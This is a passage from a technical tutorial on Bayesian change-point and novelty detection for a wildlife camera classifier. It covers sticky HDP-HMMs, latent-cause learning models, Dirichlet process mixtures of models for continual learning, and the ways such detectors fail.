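Each tenfold reduction in false alarms delays detection by only about five more images. At 30,000 images a day, the first limit gives nearly five false alarms a day and the last gives one every seven months. A strict limit is therefore usually worth the extra delay, unless each image after the change can do serious harm.

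No detector can do much better than this. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give a lower bound for streams of categories, such as species labels. If the probability of a false alarm before the change is at most δ, and plenty of data precede the change, the average delay is at least about

ln(1/δ) / D

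where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per input in nats. When the fox share jumps from 40% to 80%, D is 0.335. With δ = 1/1,000, the bound is about 21 images, close to the 22 that the pooled evidence needed in the first section. Better software can't remove this delay, though better features can shorten it by increasing D.

The posterior probability of a change is trustworthy only if the hazard and the predictive distributions are roughly right. Some detectors control false alarms without a hazard. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, use tests that limit the probability of any false alarm over a whole run of T observations, while the delay grows only with the logarithm of T. One of them, the generalised likelihood ratio test, tries every way of splitting the history in two. If the values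 are normal with variance 1, and the first k of n average x̄_a and the rest x̄_b, the evidence for that split is

k (n − k) (x̄_a − x̄_b)² / (2n)

The test raises an alarm if the value for any split exceeds a threshold that depends on n and the permitted false-alarm probability. The related Shiryaev–Roberts test sums the exponentials of these values instead of taking the largest, so it can combine evidence from several neighbouring splits with moderate support.

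Suppose the threshold is ln(1,000,000 / 0.01) ≈ 18.4, for a million observations and a 1% chance of a false alarm. After 1,000 badger images, the evidence for a shift of one standard deviation reaches the threshold in 39 images. With only 20 images before the change, the evidence cannot exceed 10, so the test would never detect the shift. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore require enough data on both sides of each change. They also assume independent observations, so the program should count visits rather than frames here too.

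Another group of tests checks exchangeability directly. Each new image gets a score, and the program ranks it among the scores of all earlier images. If the stream is exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. The program starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that the ranks are not equally likely. While the stream is exchangeable, the expected value of this money never exceeds 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1/1,000.

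Such a test may be too sensitive for a deployed camera, since more night pictures in winter already violate exchangeability. *WATCH* (2025) weights the earlier scores unequally in the ranking, so a designer can test for departures from an expected shift. Its methods adapt to mild shifts, raise an alarm for severe ones and help trace the cause.

### Regimes that return

The run-length method cannot recognise when an earlier regime returns. When the badgers' winter coats come back after a summer, it has to learn their appearance from scratch, and its predictions are less certain each time until it has estimated the mean again.

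A hidden Markov model can recognize a regime that returns because it gives every regime a permanent label. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each next regime, which depends only on the current one. The usual version needs a fixed number of regimes. The hierarchical Dirichlet process hidden Markov model, or HDP-HMM, removes this limit by giving each row of the table its own Dirichlet process. All the rows share a common list of regimes, with overall weights β_1, β_2 and so on from a stick-breaking process. Without the common list, each row would have its own separate regimes, and the model could never return to an earlier regime after leaving it.

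Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, found that this model switches too easily. Nothing in its prior distinguishes staying in a regime from moving to another, so it tends to create several copies of one regime and jump rapidly between them. Their sticky prior adds a weight κ to staying. On average, the probability of moving from regime j to regime k is

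(α β_k + κ) / (α + κ) if k = j

α β_k / (α + κ) if k ≠ j

Here α controls how closely each row follows the overall weights. A separate parameter γ controls how readily new regimes appear in the common list, as α does for new clusters in the CRP. The prior probability of a new regime is the total weight of the regimes not yet seen.

Suppose summer has an overall weight of 0.5, winter 0.4 and all unseen regimes 0.1, with α = 1 and κ = 999. Before the program has observed any transitions, a camera in its summer regime has three options for the next image:

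| Option | Prior probability | Penalty (nats) | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in summer | 99.95% | – | – |
| Recall winter | 0.04% | 7.8 | 16 |
| Create a new regime | 0.01% | 9.2 | 27 |

The last column assumes a shift of one standard deviation and, for a new regime, an unknown mean with s = 10. Recalling winter is faster than detecting a new regime mainly because the program has already estimated where winter images lie.

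On a stream, the program keeps a probability for each regime. When an image arrives, it multiplies these probabilities by the transition probabilities and, for each regime, sums the results over the possible previous regimes. It then multiplies each sum by the image's predictive density under that regime and divides by the total. It includes a new regime as one more possibility, with a predictive density computed from the base distribution.

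The program can also learn the transition probabilities by adding the observed transitions to the prior weights. The longer it goes without observing a change, the lower the probability it assigns to one. After a million consecutive summer images, the probability of moving to winter falls to about 0.00004%. The prior probability of novelty declines similarly under the CRP, but here the penalty still applies only once per change, so the program needs about 30 images to detect the change instead of 16.

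Fox and colleagues tested the model on recordings of 21 meetings, where the task is to work out how many people speak and who speaks when. Speakers return again and again, much like seasons or lighting conditions. The error rate is roughly the percentage of time that a program labels wrongly:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet process mixture, ignoring time | 72.67% |
| HDP-HMM without stickiness | 23.91% |
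| Sticky HDP-HMM | 17.84% |
| Best system in the 2007 competition | 18.37% |

The first row is strong evidence against using a plain mixture for this task. Even when Fox and colleagues used the true labels to merge the mixture's surplus groups, its error rate was 54.19%. The sticky model's lead over the competition system is less secure, because it depends on running the sampler five times longer on one difficult meeting. Without the longer run, the sticky model's error rate was 19.01%. However, the competition system needed a lot of tuning on similar recordings.

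Stickiness helped most when each speaker's voice was modelled as a mixture of several normal distributions. With a single normal distribution per speaker, stickiness lowered the error rate only from 36.89% to 34.97%. A camera regime that contains several species also needs a mixture, so it probably needs stickiness too. But Fox and colleagues analysed finished recordings with thousands of sampling rounds, and some runs still got stuck in poor solutions. The results don't show how well a single pass over a live stream would work.

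The settings in these models affect false alarms and delay differently. For the shift of one standard deviation, a tenfold increase in each has roughly these effects:

| Setting | Effect on false alarms | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| CRP concentration parameter | More single images flagged as new | Removes 2.3 nats from a penalty of 74 or more, so the shift still goes unnoticed |
| Hazard rate | About ten times as many false changes | About five images shorter |
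| Stickiness κ, when already large | About a tenth as many false changes | About five images longer |
| γ in the HDP-HMM | More old regimes mistaken for new ones | Shorter for new regimes, longer for recalled ones |

A designer can therefore set the hazard or stickiness from how often the camera's conditions change, and the concentration parameter from how often new species appear. Using one number for both would make the model poor at detecting changed conditions, new species, or both.

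### Latent causes in animal learning

Research on conditioning offers an example of inferring a new cause without unlearning an old one. In a typical experiment, an animal learns that a light predicts a shock. The experimenter then repeatedly shows the light without the shock, a procedure called extinction, and the animal gradually stops reacting to the light.

An extinguished reaction can return after a delay, and a few new pairings of light and shock restore it much faster than the animal first learned it. It can also return when the surroundings change, which researchers call renewal. For instance, the reaction can return when an animal learns the association in one box, undergoes extinction in another and then goes back to the first. These findings count against a simple theory in which extinction erases the association because each missing shock is a prediction error that lowers the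 expected danger.

Gershman, Blei and Niv explained such findings in 2010 with a model in which the animal groups its experiences by latent cause. *The computational nature of memory modification*, which presents a later theory in the same line, states the central idea that the animal infers a new cause when the existing ones predict current events poorly. In an example from *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, one cause produces lights with shocks and another produces lights without them. The animal learns a separate expectation of shock for each cause, so what it learns during extinction doesn't overwrite the first association.

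These models often use a CRP prior, as *Misclassification in memory modification* does for mice in a fear-conditioning task. This can work despite the problem with time. For example, suppose an animal has seen 20 lights with shocks, α = 1, and each cause starts as if it had produced 0.1 of a shock and 0.1 of an omission, which expresses a belief that causes are consistent. On the first trial without a shock, the prior weight times the likelihood is 20 × 0.1/20.2 = 0.10 for the old cause and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for a new one. The new cause is therefore about 83% probable after that trial.

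If the next ten lights without shocks are all assigned to the new cause, the old cause still predicts a shock with a probability of 99.5%. After a single new pairing of light and shock, the old cause is active again with a probability of about 97%, which explains the fast relearning. The CRP works here because the old cause has only 20 trials and the missing shock is strong evidence. After thousands of trials, or with a subtler change, the animal would also need a sticky prior.

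Renewal follows if the surroundings help to identify the active cause. In *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, a change of surroundings shifts the learner's belief about which cause is active, without directly changing the associations. Returning to the first box makes the first cause more probable again. For the camera, a timestamp or an infrared flag could serve the same purpose, so that the program returns to its night regime before it has processed enough images to identify that regime from them.

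People may organise sequences of events in a similar way. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* uses a library of latent causes to model how people learn different kinds of story. Each cause has its own record of which events tend to follow which. A large prediction error makes the current cause improbable, so an earlier cause or a new one becomes more probable.

Experiments on mice challenge the latent-cause account of how animals preserve memories. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. They then played A without the reward to one group until the mice stopped reacting to it. These mice later relearned A within a few trials, as expected if the memory had been protected.

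Another group had the same unrewarded sessions with A, followed by days on which only B sounded and was sometimes followed by a reward. These mice relearned A slowly but B quickly. This conflicts with latent-cause models, which predict that the memory of A should survive because the mice had already assigned the unrewarded trials to a separate cause. Jeong and colleagues explain the result with a model that stores how likely it is that each tone came before a given reward. In this model, rewards without A weaken the memory of A even after the mice have stopped reacting to it.

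The result counts against latent causes as a complete theory of animal memory, although it comes from a preprint and other laboratories have not yet repeated it. It doesn't affect the use of latent causes in a detector, because the designer decides what the program stores. A program that saves the parameters of its summer regime can restore them exactly, whatever happens during the winter.

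## Keeping one model for each regime

A stored cause can also describe how an outcome depends on an input. Each cause is then a predictive model. A regime counts as new when, after allowing for the prior weights, a new model explains the latest outcomes better than any stored one, even if the inputs look familiar.

Suppose a program predicts how many badger photographs the camera will take each night. Let x be the evening temperature and y the number of photographs, both on a scale where 0 is average. In a normal year badgers are more active on warm evenings, and the stored model predicts y = x with a standard deviation of 1. In a drought the pattern reverses to y = −x. The program has data from 100 normal nights, and α = 1. A new model has the form y = bx, where the slope b has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1.

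On a warm evening with x = 2, the camera takes few photographs, and y = −2. Neither value is unusual alone, but the stored model predicted y = 2, so its product is 100 × 0.000134 = 0.0134. A new model predicts y with mean 0 and variance 1 + 2² = 5, which gives a product of 0.120. The probability of a new regime is therefore about 90%. On an evening of average temperature, both models make the same prediction, so the probability stays at its prior value of 1/101 whatever the outcome.

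### The loop

The program follows the one-pass update described earlier, except that it scores the outcome y given the input x. It multiplies each stored model's prior weight by p(y | x, model k), and for a new model it multiplies α by p(y | x, new model). It then chooses a stored model or creates a new one, and updates only that model. It uses the updated model to predict the next outcome and, if it controls something, to select an action.

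Updating only the chosen model protects the others from being overwritten. Some programs instead update every model in proportion to its probability, which has nearly the same effect when one model is clearly the best. Acting on the chosen model makes sense only if the regime lasts at least until the next input. The loop also needs outcomes, so it can't quickly raise an alarm for a classifier whose correct labels arrive months later.

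### From mixtures of tasks to lifelong learning

*Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* (Jerfel, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) used a CRP to group whole tasks, such as fitting a curve to a few points. Each group had its own starting weights, from which a neural network could learn that kind of task in a few gradient steps (small weight changes that reduce the error). The curve-fitting tasks used polynomials at first, sine waves from iteration 4,000 and sawtooth waves from iteration 7,000. The program created a second group at iteration 4,000 and a third shortly after 7,000.

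In another experiment, the models learned to classify photographs altered by one artistic filter, then a second, then a third. At the end, the growing mixture was more accurate on the first two filters than mixtures with a fixed number of causes. The fixed mixtures were better on each filter while it was in use, so keeping accuracy on old tasks meant losing some on the current one.

*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018) applied the idea to simulated robots. Each cause is a dynamics model, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The program tries 1,000 random sequences of ten actions in the chosen model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

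In one trial, a six-legged robot alternated every 500 steps between walking normally and walking with crippled legs. The program recognised both conditions when they returned. A single model that kept adapting to the latest data did worse in its second and third periods of normal walking than in its first. In a longer trial that also included turns, the single model performed within 10% of the mixture during the first 500 steps of normal walking. Nagabandi and colleagues report that its performance was 200% lower during the last 500.

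The mixture didn't always help. On hills and basins, the program kept a single model, because that model's starting weights adapted easily from one slope to another. The single model also did well when a motor fault stayed the same throughout a trial.

Nagabandi and colleagues used a plain CRP with α = 1, even though it is weak at detecting changes over time. This probably worked because each score covered 16 recent transitions. The six-legged robot's state has 50 variables, so a crippled leg could affect up to 800 predicted numbers in each score, enough to easily outweigh the prior.

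*A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2020) addresses image classification, where the label is unavailable at prediction time. Each cause therefore has two networks, a classifier and a density model of its images. During training, the program scores both the image and its label. After training, it uses the image densities to weight the classifiers.

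*Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Chen and Dong, 2021) pairs each environment model with a policy, the network that selects actions. When the environment changes, the program takes random actions to collect a few observations, uses them to identify the environment, and continues training from the matching policy. Wang, Chen and Dong changed the environment 50 times in each task and report better results than existing methods. Their follow-up, *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models* (2022), mainly improved the starting weights of new models.

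### A likelihood for a model with no data

In the badger example, the program can average over every possible slope of a new model. It can't do this for the hundreds of thousands of weights in a neural network, so these systems use substitutes:

- Jerfel and colleagues draw starting weights from a prior shared by all causes and adapt them to the task with a few gradient steps.
- Nagabandi and colleagues train the starting weights in advance so that they adapt quickly, then take one gradient step on recent observations.
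- Lee and colleagues score randomly initialised networks.
- Wang and colleagues score a freshly initialised environment model in their 2021 system. In 2022 they started from weights trained on many randomly varied versions of the task.

Adapting a new model before scoring it can give it an unfair advantage, because it may already have fitted the observations used to score it. Nagabandi and colleagues avoid this by adapting on one set of 16 observations and scoring on another. Jerfel and colleagues adapt and score on the same observations, but they do the same for the existing causes.

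A random network has the opposite problem. It predicts poorly in any real regime, so the program may keep using an unsuitable old model. Pretraining the starting weights makes the comparison fairer but requires data from similar regimes.

Another difficulty with the 2022 system is that it scores each model against a different target. It compares the model's estimate of future reward with the reward just received plus the same model's estimate for the next state, so the scores aren't strictly densities of the same observation.

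As in DP-BOA, α then acts as a correction to high-dimensional densities rather than a belief about how often new groups appear. Lee and colleagues set log α to −400 for handwritten digits in five groups, which gives a prior weight of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴.

| log α | Average number of models | Accuracy | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −600 | 3.2 | 54.0% | 362,000 |
| −400 | 5.0 | 93.2% | 524,000 |
| 80 | 14.4 | 93.5% | 1,440,000 |

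Having too few models ruined accuracy, while having too many mostly wasted memory. When the right α is unclear, it therefore seems safer to set it too high and merge models later. However, Lee and colleagues already knew the correct number of groups and chose α so that the program would create five models for the five groups, although they didn't give it the boundaries between them.

### A sticky mixture of Gaussian processes

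*Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem of scoring an untrained network by using a Gaussian process for each dynamics model. A Gaussian process gives a predictive distribution even with no data. With the paper's settings, a model with no data predicts that the state will not change, with an uncertainty set in advance. Xu and colleagues choose this uncertainty by hand for the first model and estimate it from all the data so far for later models.

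They tested the method in three simulations, in which the regimes came round in a cycle:

| | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Swing a pole upright on a moving cart | Make a two-legged robot run fast | Turn left without hitting another car |
| What changes | Mass and length of the pole (four combinations) | Mass of the torso (two values) | Route of the other car (three routes) |
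| Maximum steps per visit to a regime | 600 | 600 | 120 |
| α | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Observations before the merging test | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Merging limit | 20 | 10 | 70 |

Their sticky rule replaces the size of each cause with a count of past transitions. If model j is in use, the prior weights for the next observation are:

weight of model k = number of past moves from j to k, plus β if k = j

weight of a new model = α

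They set β = 1 throughout. After 600 steps in one cart-pole regime, staying has a weight of about 600 and starting a new model has a weight of 0.1, so switching to a new model carries a penalty of ln 6,000, or 8.7 nats. This penalty applies only once per change, because a new model has no history and staying with it at first has a weight of just 1.

When each observation belongs to exactly one model, as in their program, the rule gives a weight of zero to any stored model that has never followed the current one, so the program can't recall that model directly. For example, when the first cart-pole regime returns after the fourth, the program has to create a new model and rely on merging to combine it with the old one. The sticky HDP-HMM avoids this by giving every regime an overall weight.

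Once a new model has the number of observations given in the table, the program compares its predictions at those points with the predictions of each older model and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences. If the smallest total is within the limit, the program merges the new model with that older one. If the program moves on before a new model has enough observations, it merges that model with the most similar neighbour in time. The limits correspond to 1.3, 2 and 7 nats per observation, so a designer can't copy them from one problem to another. Xu and colleagues found their settings by searching over many values.

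The assigned regimes generally matched the true ones, with some delay after each change. In the cart-pole simulation, a plain Dirichlet process prior gave less accurate assignments, and leaving out the merging produced surplus models. Xu and colleagues present the assignment accuracies only as graphs, which compare their sticky method with a mixture of neural networks under the plain prior. The network mixture's accuracy on the cart-pole fell as more regimes appeared. At the intersection, it reliably identified only the second of the three routes. The sticky method also made mistakes there, perhaps because cars on different routes pass through the same places.

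The next table averages the rewards over the regimes in each simulation. Higher is better, and the scales differ between simulations.

| Method | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky mixture of Gaussian processes | 181.2 | 35.1 | 56.0 |
| Single Gaussian process | 173.4 | −9.3 | 45.7 |
| Single neural network | 170.8 | 14.7 | 30.8 |
| Attentive neural process | 169.6 | −12.5 | 47.9 |
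| Network with meta-learned starting weights | 139.4 | −60.9 | 39.6 |
| Mixture of neural networks, plain prior | 177.9 | −41.1 | 41.8 |

Comparing the first two rows is the fairest test of separate models, since both rows use Gaussian processes. Separate models helped in all three simulations, and helped most on the half-cheetah.

The gap between the first and last rows is much harder to interpret, because both the prior and the type of model differ. Xu and colleagues also ran a mixture of networks with the sticky rule, and it performed about as well as the network mixture with the plain prior. Most of the advantage over the network mixtures therefore seems to come from the Gaussian processes, which learn from less data. The sticky mixture of Gaussian processes needed about 600 observations per cart-pole regime, while Xu and colleagues give a figure of around 1,500 for a neural network.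 It also started untrained, whereas the networks had already trained on ten episodes from every regime.

On the half-cheetah, the mixture of networks did far worse than a single network. Dividing the data among several models can hurt performance if each model gets too little data or if the program divides the data wrongly.

### Using one adaptive model instead

A single network can also remember old regimes if it keeps some past examples and mixes them into its training, a method called replay. Lee and colleagues compared their mixture with replay, using a store of 1,000 images. The stream came from either CIFAR-10, with its ten classes split into five pairs, or CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes split into 20 groups.

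| Stream | Mixture | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pair once | 45.2% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, whole sequence ten times | 47.1% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, each group once | 20.1% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100, whole sequence ten times | 20.7% | 14.5% |

Replay gained more than the mixture when regimes returned, because each return refreshed replay's store of examples. This put replay ahead on CIFAR-10, but the mixture kept its lead with 20 groups, where the store had room for only about 50 images per group. Both methods fell far short of ordinary training on shuffled images, which reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% with 20 groups.

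A model can also adapt to recent observations supplied in its input, without changing its weights. The attentive neural process in the comparison by Xu and colleagues does roughly this, using 100 example observations. It scored slightly higher than the sticky mixture on one of the three intersection routes but lower on average. In 2021, Wang and colleagues included a recurrent network that reads the last five observations among their comparison methods.

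These are small models with short histories, so they provide little evidence about a large current model that has trained on many regimes and can read thousands of observations. Such a model doesn't have to decide when to create or recall a separate model, which removes two sources of error. But a regime's observations can drop out of its input during a long absence, and its predictions don't directly give the probability that the current regime is new. A designer could combine the two approaches by saving a few hundred observations from each regime and returning them to the model's input when the regime seems to be back. The experiments above can't show whether this would beat a mixture of separate models.

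### When separate models are worth the cost

Separate models are most useful when regimes differ sharply, last long enough to provide training data, and recur. The cart-pole simulation meets all three conditions. Each regime lasts at most 600 steps at a time, about as long as the program needs to learn it, so a program that started afresh after every change would spend all of that time learning. If regimes never recur, the stored models serve only as a record. If regimes differ only slightly, as the slopes did for Nagabandi and colleagues' robot, a single model can adapt and learn from all the data.

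The memory needed depends on the size of each model. A dynamics network like those of Nagabandi and colleagues has about half a million weights and takes up 2 megabytes, so storing a hundred is easy. A model with a billion weights would take 2 gigabytes per regime, even at two bytes per weight. Lee and colleagues reduced the total number of weights by 38% on handwritten digits, with almost no loss of accuracy, by letting new models reuse features from earlier ones. Gaussian processes must also store observations, and the time for an exact prediction grows with the cube of their number. Xu and colleagues therefore cut each model's stored observations to between 1,300 and 1,800 once there were too many.

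A new regime's model starts slowly because it has little data. Lee and colleagues collect 500 or 1,000 unfamiliar examples before training a new model, since a network trained on a single image would overfit badly. Their method assumes that these examples all come from the same source, which is doubtful if two new species arrive in the same season. Wang and colleagues suggest initializing a new policy from an existing one, which can work better than random weights even though the old policy is for a different environment.

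Choosing the wrong stored model can cause more errors than forgetting. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, each classifier was 88.2% accurate on its own pair of classes, both just after training and at the end of the stream, so the classifiers had forgotten nothing. But the density models identified the right pair only 48.2% of the time, which explains most of the drop to an overall accuracy of 45.2%. They were deep generative models of whole images, and Nalisnick and colleagues had found that the densities from such models don't reliably show whether an input is familiar. Where regimes last for many inputs, the program can rely on its previous choice, as the sticky rule does, and most of its mistakes should then fall just after a change. Lee and colleagues' test images weren't grouped by regime, so each one required a fresh choice.

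## How the detector fails and how to test it

A Dirichlet process mixture can infer several causes where only one exists, even when it assumes the right form of distribution for that cause. It can also fail because the assumed form is wrong, because the features don't separate a new species from an old one, or because updating the model hides a slow change. Some changes never appear in the data. Several of these faults look alike on a chart of daily alarms, so a designer needs to know the mechanism behind each.

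### Surplus causes

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, studied a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions applied to data from a single standard normal. The mixture components had the correct variance, the base distribution was standard normal, and α was 1. They proved that the posterior probability of a single cluster approaches 0 rather than 1 as the data accumulate, and the proof extends to any fixed α.

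The reason is the number of possible groupings. With n images and α = 1, the prior probability that all of them share one cause is (n − 1)!/n!, or 1/n. The prior probability that one particular image stands apart from the rest is 1/[n(n − 1)]. But any of the n images could be the separate one, so these groupings together have a probability of 1/(n − 1), about the same as the probability that all the images share one cause.

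The data don't rule out these groupings either. Setting an image x apart multiplies the density of the data by roughly p(x | new)/p(x | known). This ratio is below 1 for most images and far above 1 for a few in the tails. Its average over images from the known cause is exactly 1:

∫ p(x | known) × [p(x | new) / p(x | known)] dx = ∫ p(x | new) dx = 1

The odds of "one image apart" against "all together" therefore tend to α. By the same argument, the odds tend to α/2 for two images apart, α/3 for three, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the probability of a single cluster tends to 0.

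This happens slowly. The sum reaches only 7.5 after 1,000 terms, and a wide base distribution delays the effect further. In the running example, the odds of one image apart typically rise only from about 0.26 with 1,000 badger images to 0.37 with a million, because most of the base distribution lies beyond the range the badger images have reached.

A second paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), extends the result to multivariate normal causes, to any number of true causes and to the Pitman–Yor process. Miller and Harrison regard it as a misuse of these models to count real populations with them, as one study did when it looked for subgroups among 216 impalas. The same posterior can still estimate the density very well, because a good estimate may include extra causes with tiny weights.

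The surplus causes do stay small under some conditions. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) studies data from K causes that differ only in their centres and have the shape the model assumes. If α is fixed and large enough, the number of clusters grows in proportion to ln n, but the share of inputs outside the K largest clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. For scale, 1/√n is about 3% for 1,000 inputs and 0.1% for a million. The number of clusters is therefore a poor guide to the grouping, which is otherwise nearly correct.

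For a novelty detector, the position of a surplus cause matters more than its size. A surplus cause in the middle of the badger images changes almost nothing. But if an unusual badger at x = 4.4 starts its own cause, the detector raises one false alarm and may then miss a new species. If the program treats the new cause as known, the probability that an image at x = 5 is new falls from 96% to 12%, because the surplus cause predicts images there. Keeping small causes provisional, as described earlier, prevents this.

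The theorems concern the full posterior, which Gibbs sampling approximates. A one-pass program that chooses the largest product creates a surplus cause only when a badger image falls beyond the boundary, which happens about 16 times per million images in the running example. Surplus causes usually show up as a slowly growing list of tiny groups whose members a reviewer recognises as ordinary animals.

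### Two attempts to recover the true number

A prior on α removes the inconsistency in some cases. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) compares the posterior probability of t + s clusters with that of t clusters. With a fixed α, the ratio contains the constant factor α^s. With a prior on α, that factor becomes the average of α^s given t clusters, which shrinks roughly as 1/(ln n)^s because the posterior for α shifts towards 0 as the data set grows. This can be enough to offset the large number of ways to split off a few inputs.

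Their proof has several conditions:

- The prior on α has a density that behaves like a power of α near zero, and it makes large values of α sufficiently rare. A gamma prior with a high enough rate qualifies.
- Each cause has a known shape with a limited range, such as a uniform distribution or a normal curve with its tails cut off.
- The centres of the causes are farther apart than the width of that range, so the causes never overlap.

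In their worked example with a uniform shape, a gamma prior with a rate of 38 or more is sufficient for consistency. If its shape parameter is 1, that prior's mean is at most 0.026. For ordinary normal curves, they proved consistency only when every input has the same value. The badger images vary, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The effect is also slow. Under the gamma prior with a = b = 1, the mean of α falls only from about 0.12 with 1,000 badger images to about 0.07 with a million. A smaller α makes new species harder to detect, which is a large sacrifice for a tidier list of causes.

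The other approach is to assume a finite number of causes and put a prior on that number. Such a model first draws the number of causes, K, then draws their proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. When the assumed shapes are correct, the posterior generally settles on the true K. The model can still discover new causes, because K may be larger than the number seen so far.

However, this prior can make a detector much less sensitive. Suppose the prior probability of K causes falls by 10% with each additional cause, and all proportions are equally likely for a given K. After 1,000 images of badgers alone, the prior probability that the next image has a new cause is about

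0.9 × 2 / (1,001 × 1,002) = 0.0000018

compared with 0.001 under the Chinese restaurant process with α = 1. A thousand images of one species are strong evidence that K = 1. The boundary moves from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations, and the detector misses 73% of the images from a new species centred on 5 instead of 25%. A designer could use the finite model for an overnight estimate of the number of species and keep the Chinese restaurant process for alarms.

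In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) tested how much the problem matters in practice. They simulated 50 data sets from four overlapping two-dimensional normal distributions, one of which supplied only 1% of the points. With 500 points, the Dirichlet process and finite mixtures gave similar results. With 10,000 points, the Dirichlet process mixture more often reported too many clusters, even with a prior on α.

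How the posterior was summarised made a large difference. Gibbs sampling and similar methods produce thousands of groupings, and a program has to choose one to report. Chaumeny and colleagues found that one common summary reported 161 clusters on one data set, while two others recovered exactly four clusters in all 50 large data sets. One of those two minimises the variation of information, a measure of how much two groupings differ. Surplus clusters are therefore fairly easy to remove when the model assumes the right cluster shapes.

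### Causes with the wrong shape

A badger cause may also split because badger features don't follow a normal curve. Suppose the feature still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but follows a gamma distribution with shape 4, which has a long right tail. About 1,390 badger images per million then fall beyond the boundary at 4.3, instead of 16. At 30,000 images a day, that is 42 false alarms a day instead of one every two days, all in the right tail.

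A model that keeps learning will eventually give this tail one or more causes of its own. A single normal curve with the correct mean and spread loses an average of 0.089 nats per image compared with the true distribution, or 89 nats over 1,000 images. The penalty for another cause grows only with the logarithm of the number of images, so with enough data the model always favors the split. The split also reduces false alarms, because the model now predicts images in the tail. But a reviewer may then be told that the new cause is a new species when all its images show badgers.

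A prior on a finite number of causes doesn't prevent this. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if no finite mixture of the assumed shapes matches the data exactly, the posterior probability of every finite number of causes tends to 0. The result mainly requires that mixtures of these shapes can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired. With any upper limit on the number of causes, the posterior typically settles on that limit.

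They showed the effect on simulated data sets of 50 to 10,000 points. A normal mixture settled on the correct number of components when the data came from one or two normal distributions, but its estimate kept rising with more data when the points came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. Replacing 1% of a normal mixture's data with Laplace data caused the same problem. On gene measurements from mouse brain cells, the model recovered the accepted number of cell types from 100 cells, but its estimate rose as the sample grew towards 3,008.

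Cai and colleagues expect Dirichlet process mixtures to behave the same way but did not prove it. Miller and Harrison's *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives a similar warning about the finite model it recommends. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues also think their consistency result would probably not hold if the component shape were slightly wrong.

In practice, the size of the extra causes helps to distinguish the two problems. When the model assumes the right shape, surplus causes hold a shrinking share of the images as more arrive. Causes that compensate for a wrong shape keep a substantial share, so removing small clusters doesn't eliminate them. Chaumeny and colleagues fitted a model without correlations to data in which one of the four groups had correlated features. In one example, the model used four causes to cover that group. The summary that had worked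 before reported seven clusters in most data sets.

A histogram of each known class can reveal a wrong shape before launch. The designer can then allow correlations, use a heavier-tailed distribution or start the class with two causes. More flexible shapes reduce the problem, but no assumed shape will be exactly right, so it makes sense to let several causes share the label "badger" and to tune α on held-out images, as described earlier.

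### Novel inputs that look familiar

If the network gives a new species exactly the same features as badgers, no prior or threshold can separate them. Any threshold that flags 1% of badger images will also flag 1% of the new species, and the AUROC is 0.5. Single images are nearly as hard to detect when the features only partly overlap. In the running example, the detector flags only 9% of images from a species centred on 3 and 0.05% from one centred on 1.

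Pooling images can help if the distributions differ, but no number of images can distinguish identical distributions. The narrow source from the earlier example, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, can't be detected from a single image. But ten of its images in a row are so alike that they provide about 18 nats of evidence against the badger cause, assuming the program compares the variance of recent images with the usual variance.

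The detector's output doesn't reveal complete overlap, so someone has to inspect images assigned to known causes. These should be chosen at random so that the sample includes confident assignments. If 1% of the images labelled "badger" show another species, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 10,000 does, the same chance requires about 30,000 images, so audits are a poor way to find errors this rare.

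Fixing this requires better information rather than a larger α. The designer can take features from another layer, use a different network or add a measurement such as the animal's size. Once reviewers have found enough examples, they can retrain the network to separate the two species.

### Drift hidden by updating

Updating the badger cause lets the detector follow harmless seasonal changes, but it can also hide a large change. Suppose the badger average moves by 0.0005 per image, for a total shift of 3 over 6,000 images. The program gives each new image a weight of 1/1,000 in the cause's mean, so the mean mostly reflects roughly the last 1,000 images. It then lags the true average by about 0.5.

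At that distance, the detector flags about 67 badger images per million. The expected number of alarms over all 6,000 images is less than one. The badger cause ends up centred on 3, and its upper boundary has moved from 4.3 to about 7.4. The detector now flags about 1% of images from a species centred on 5, compared with 75% at launch.

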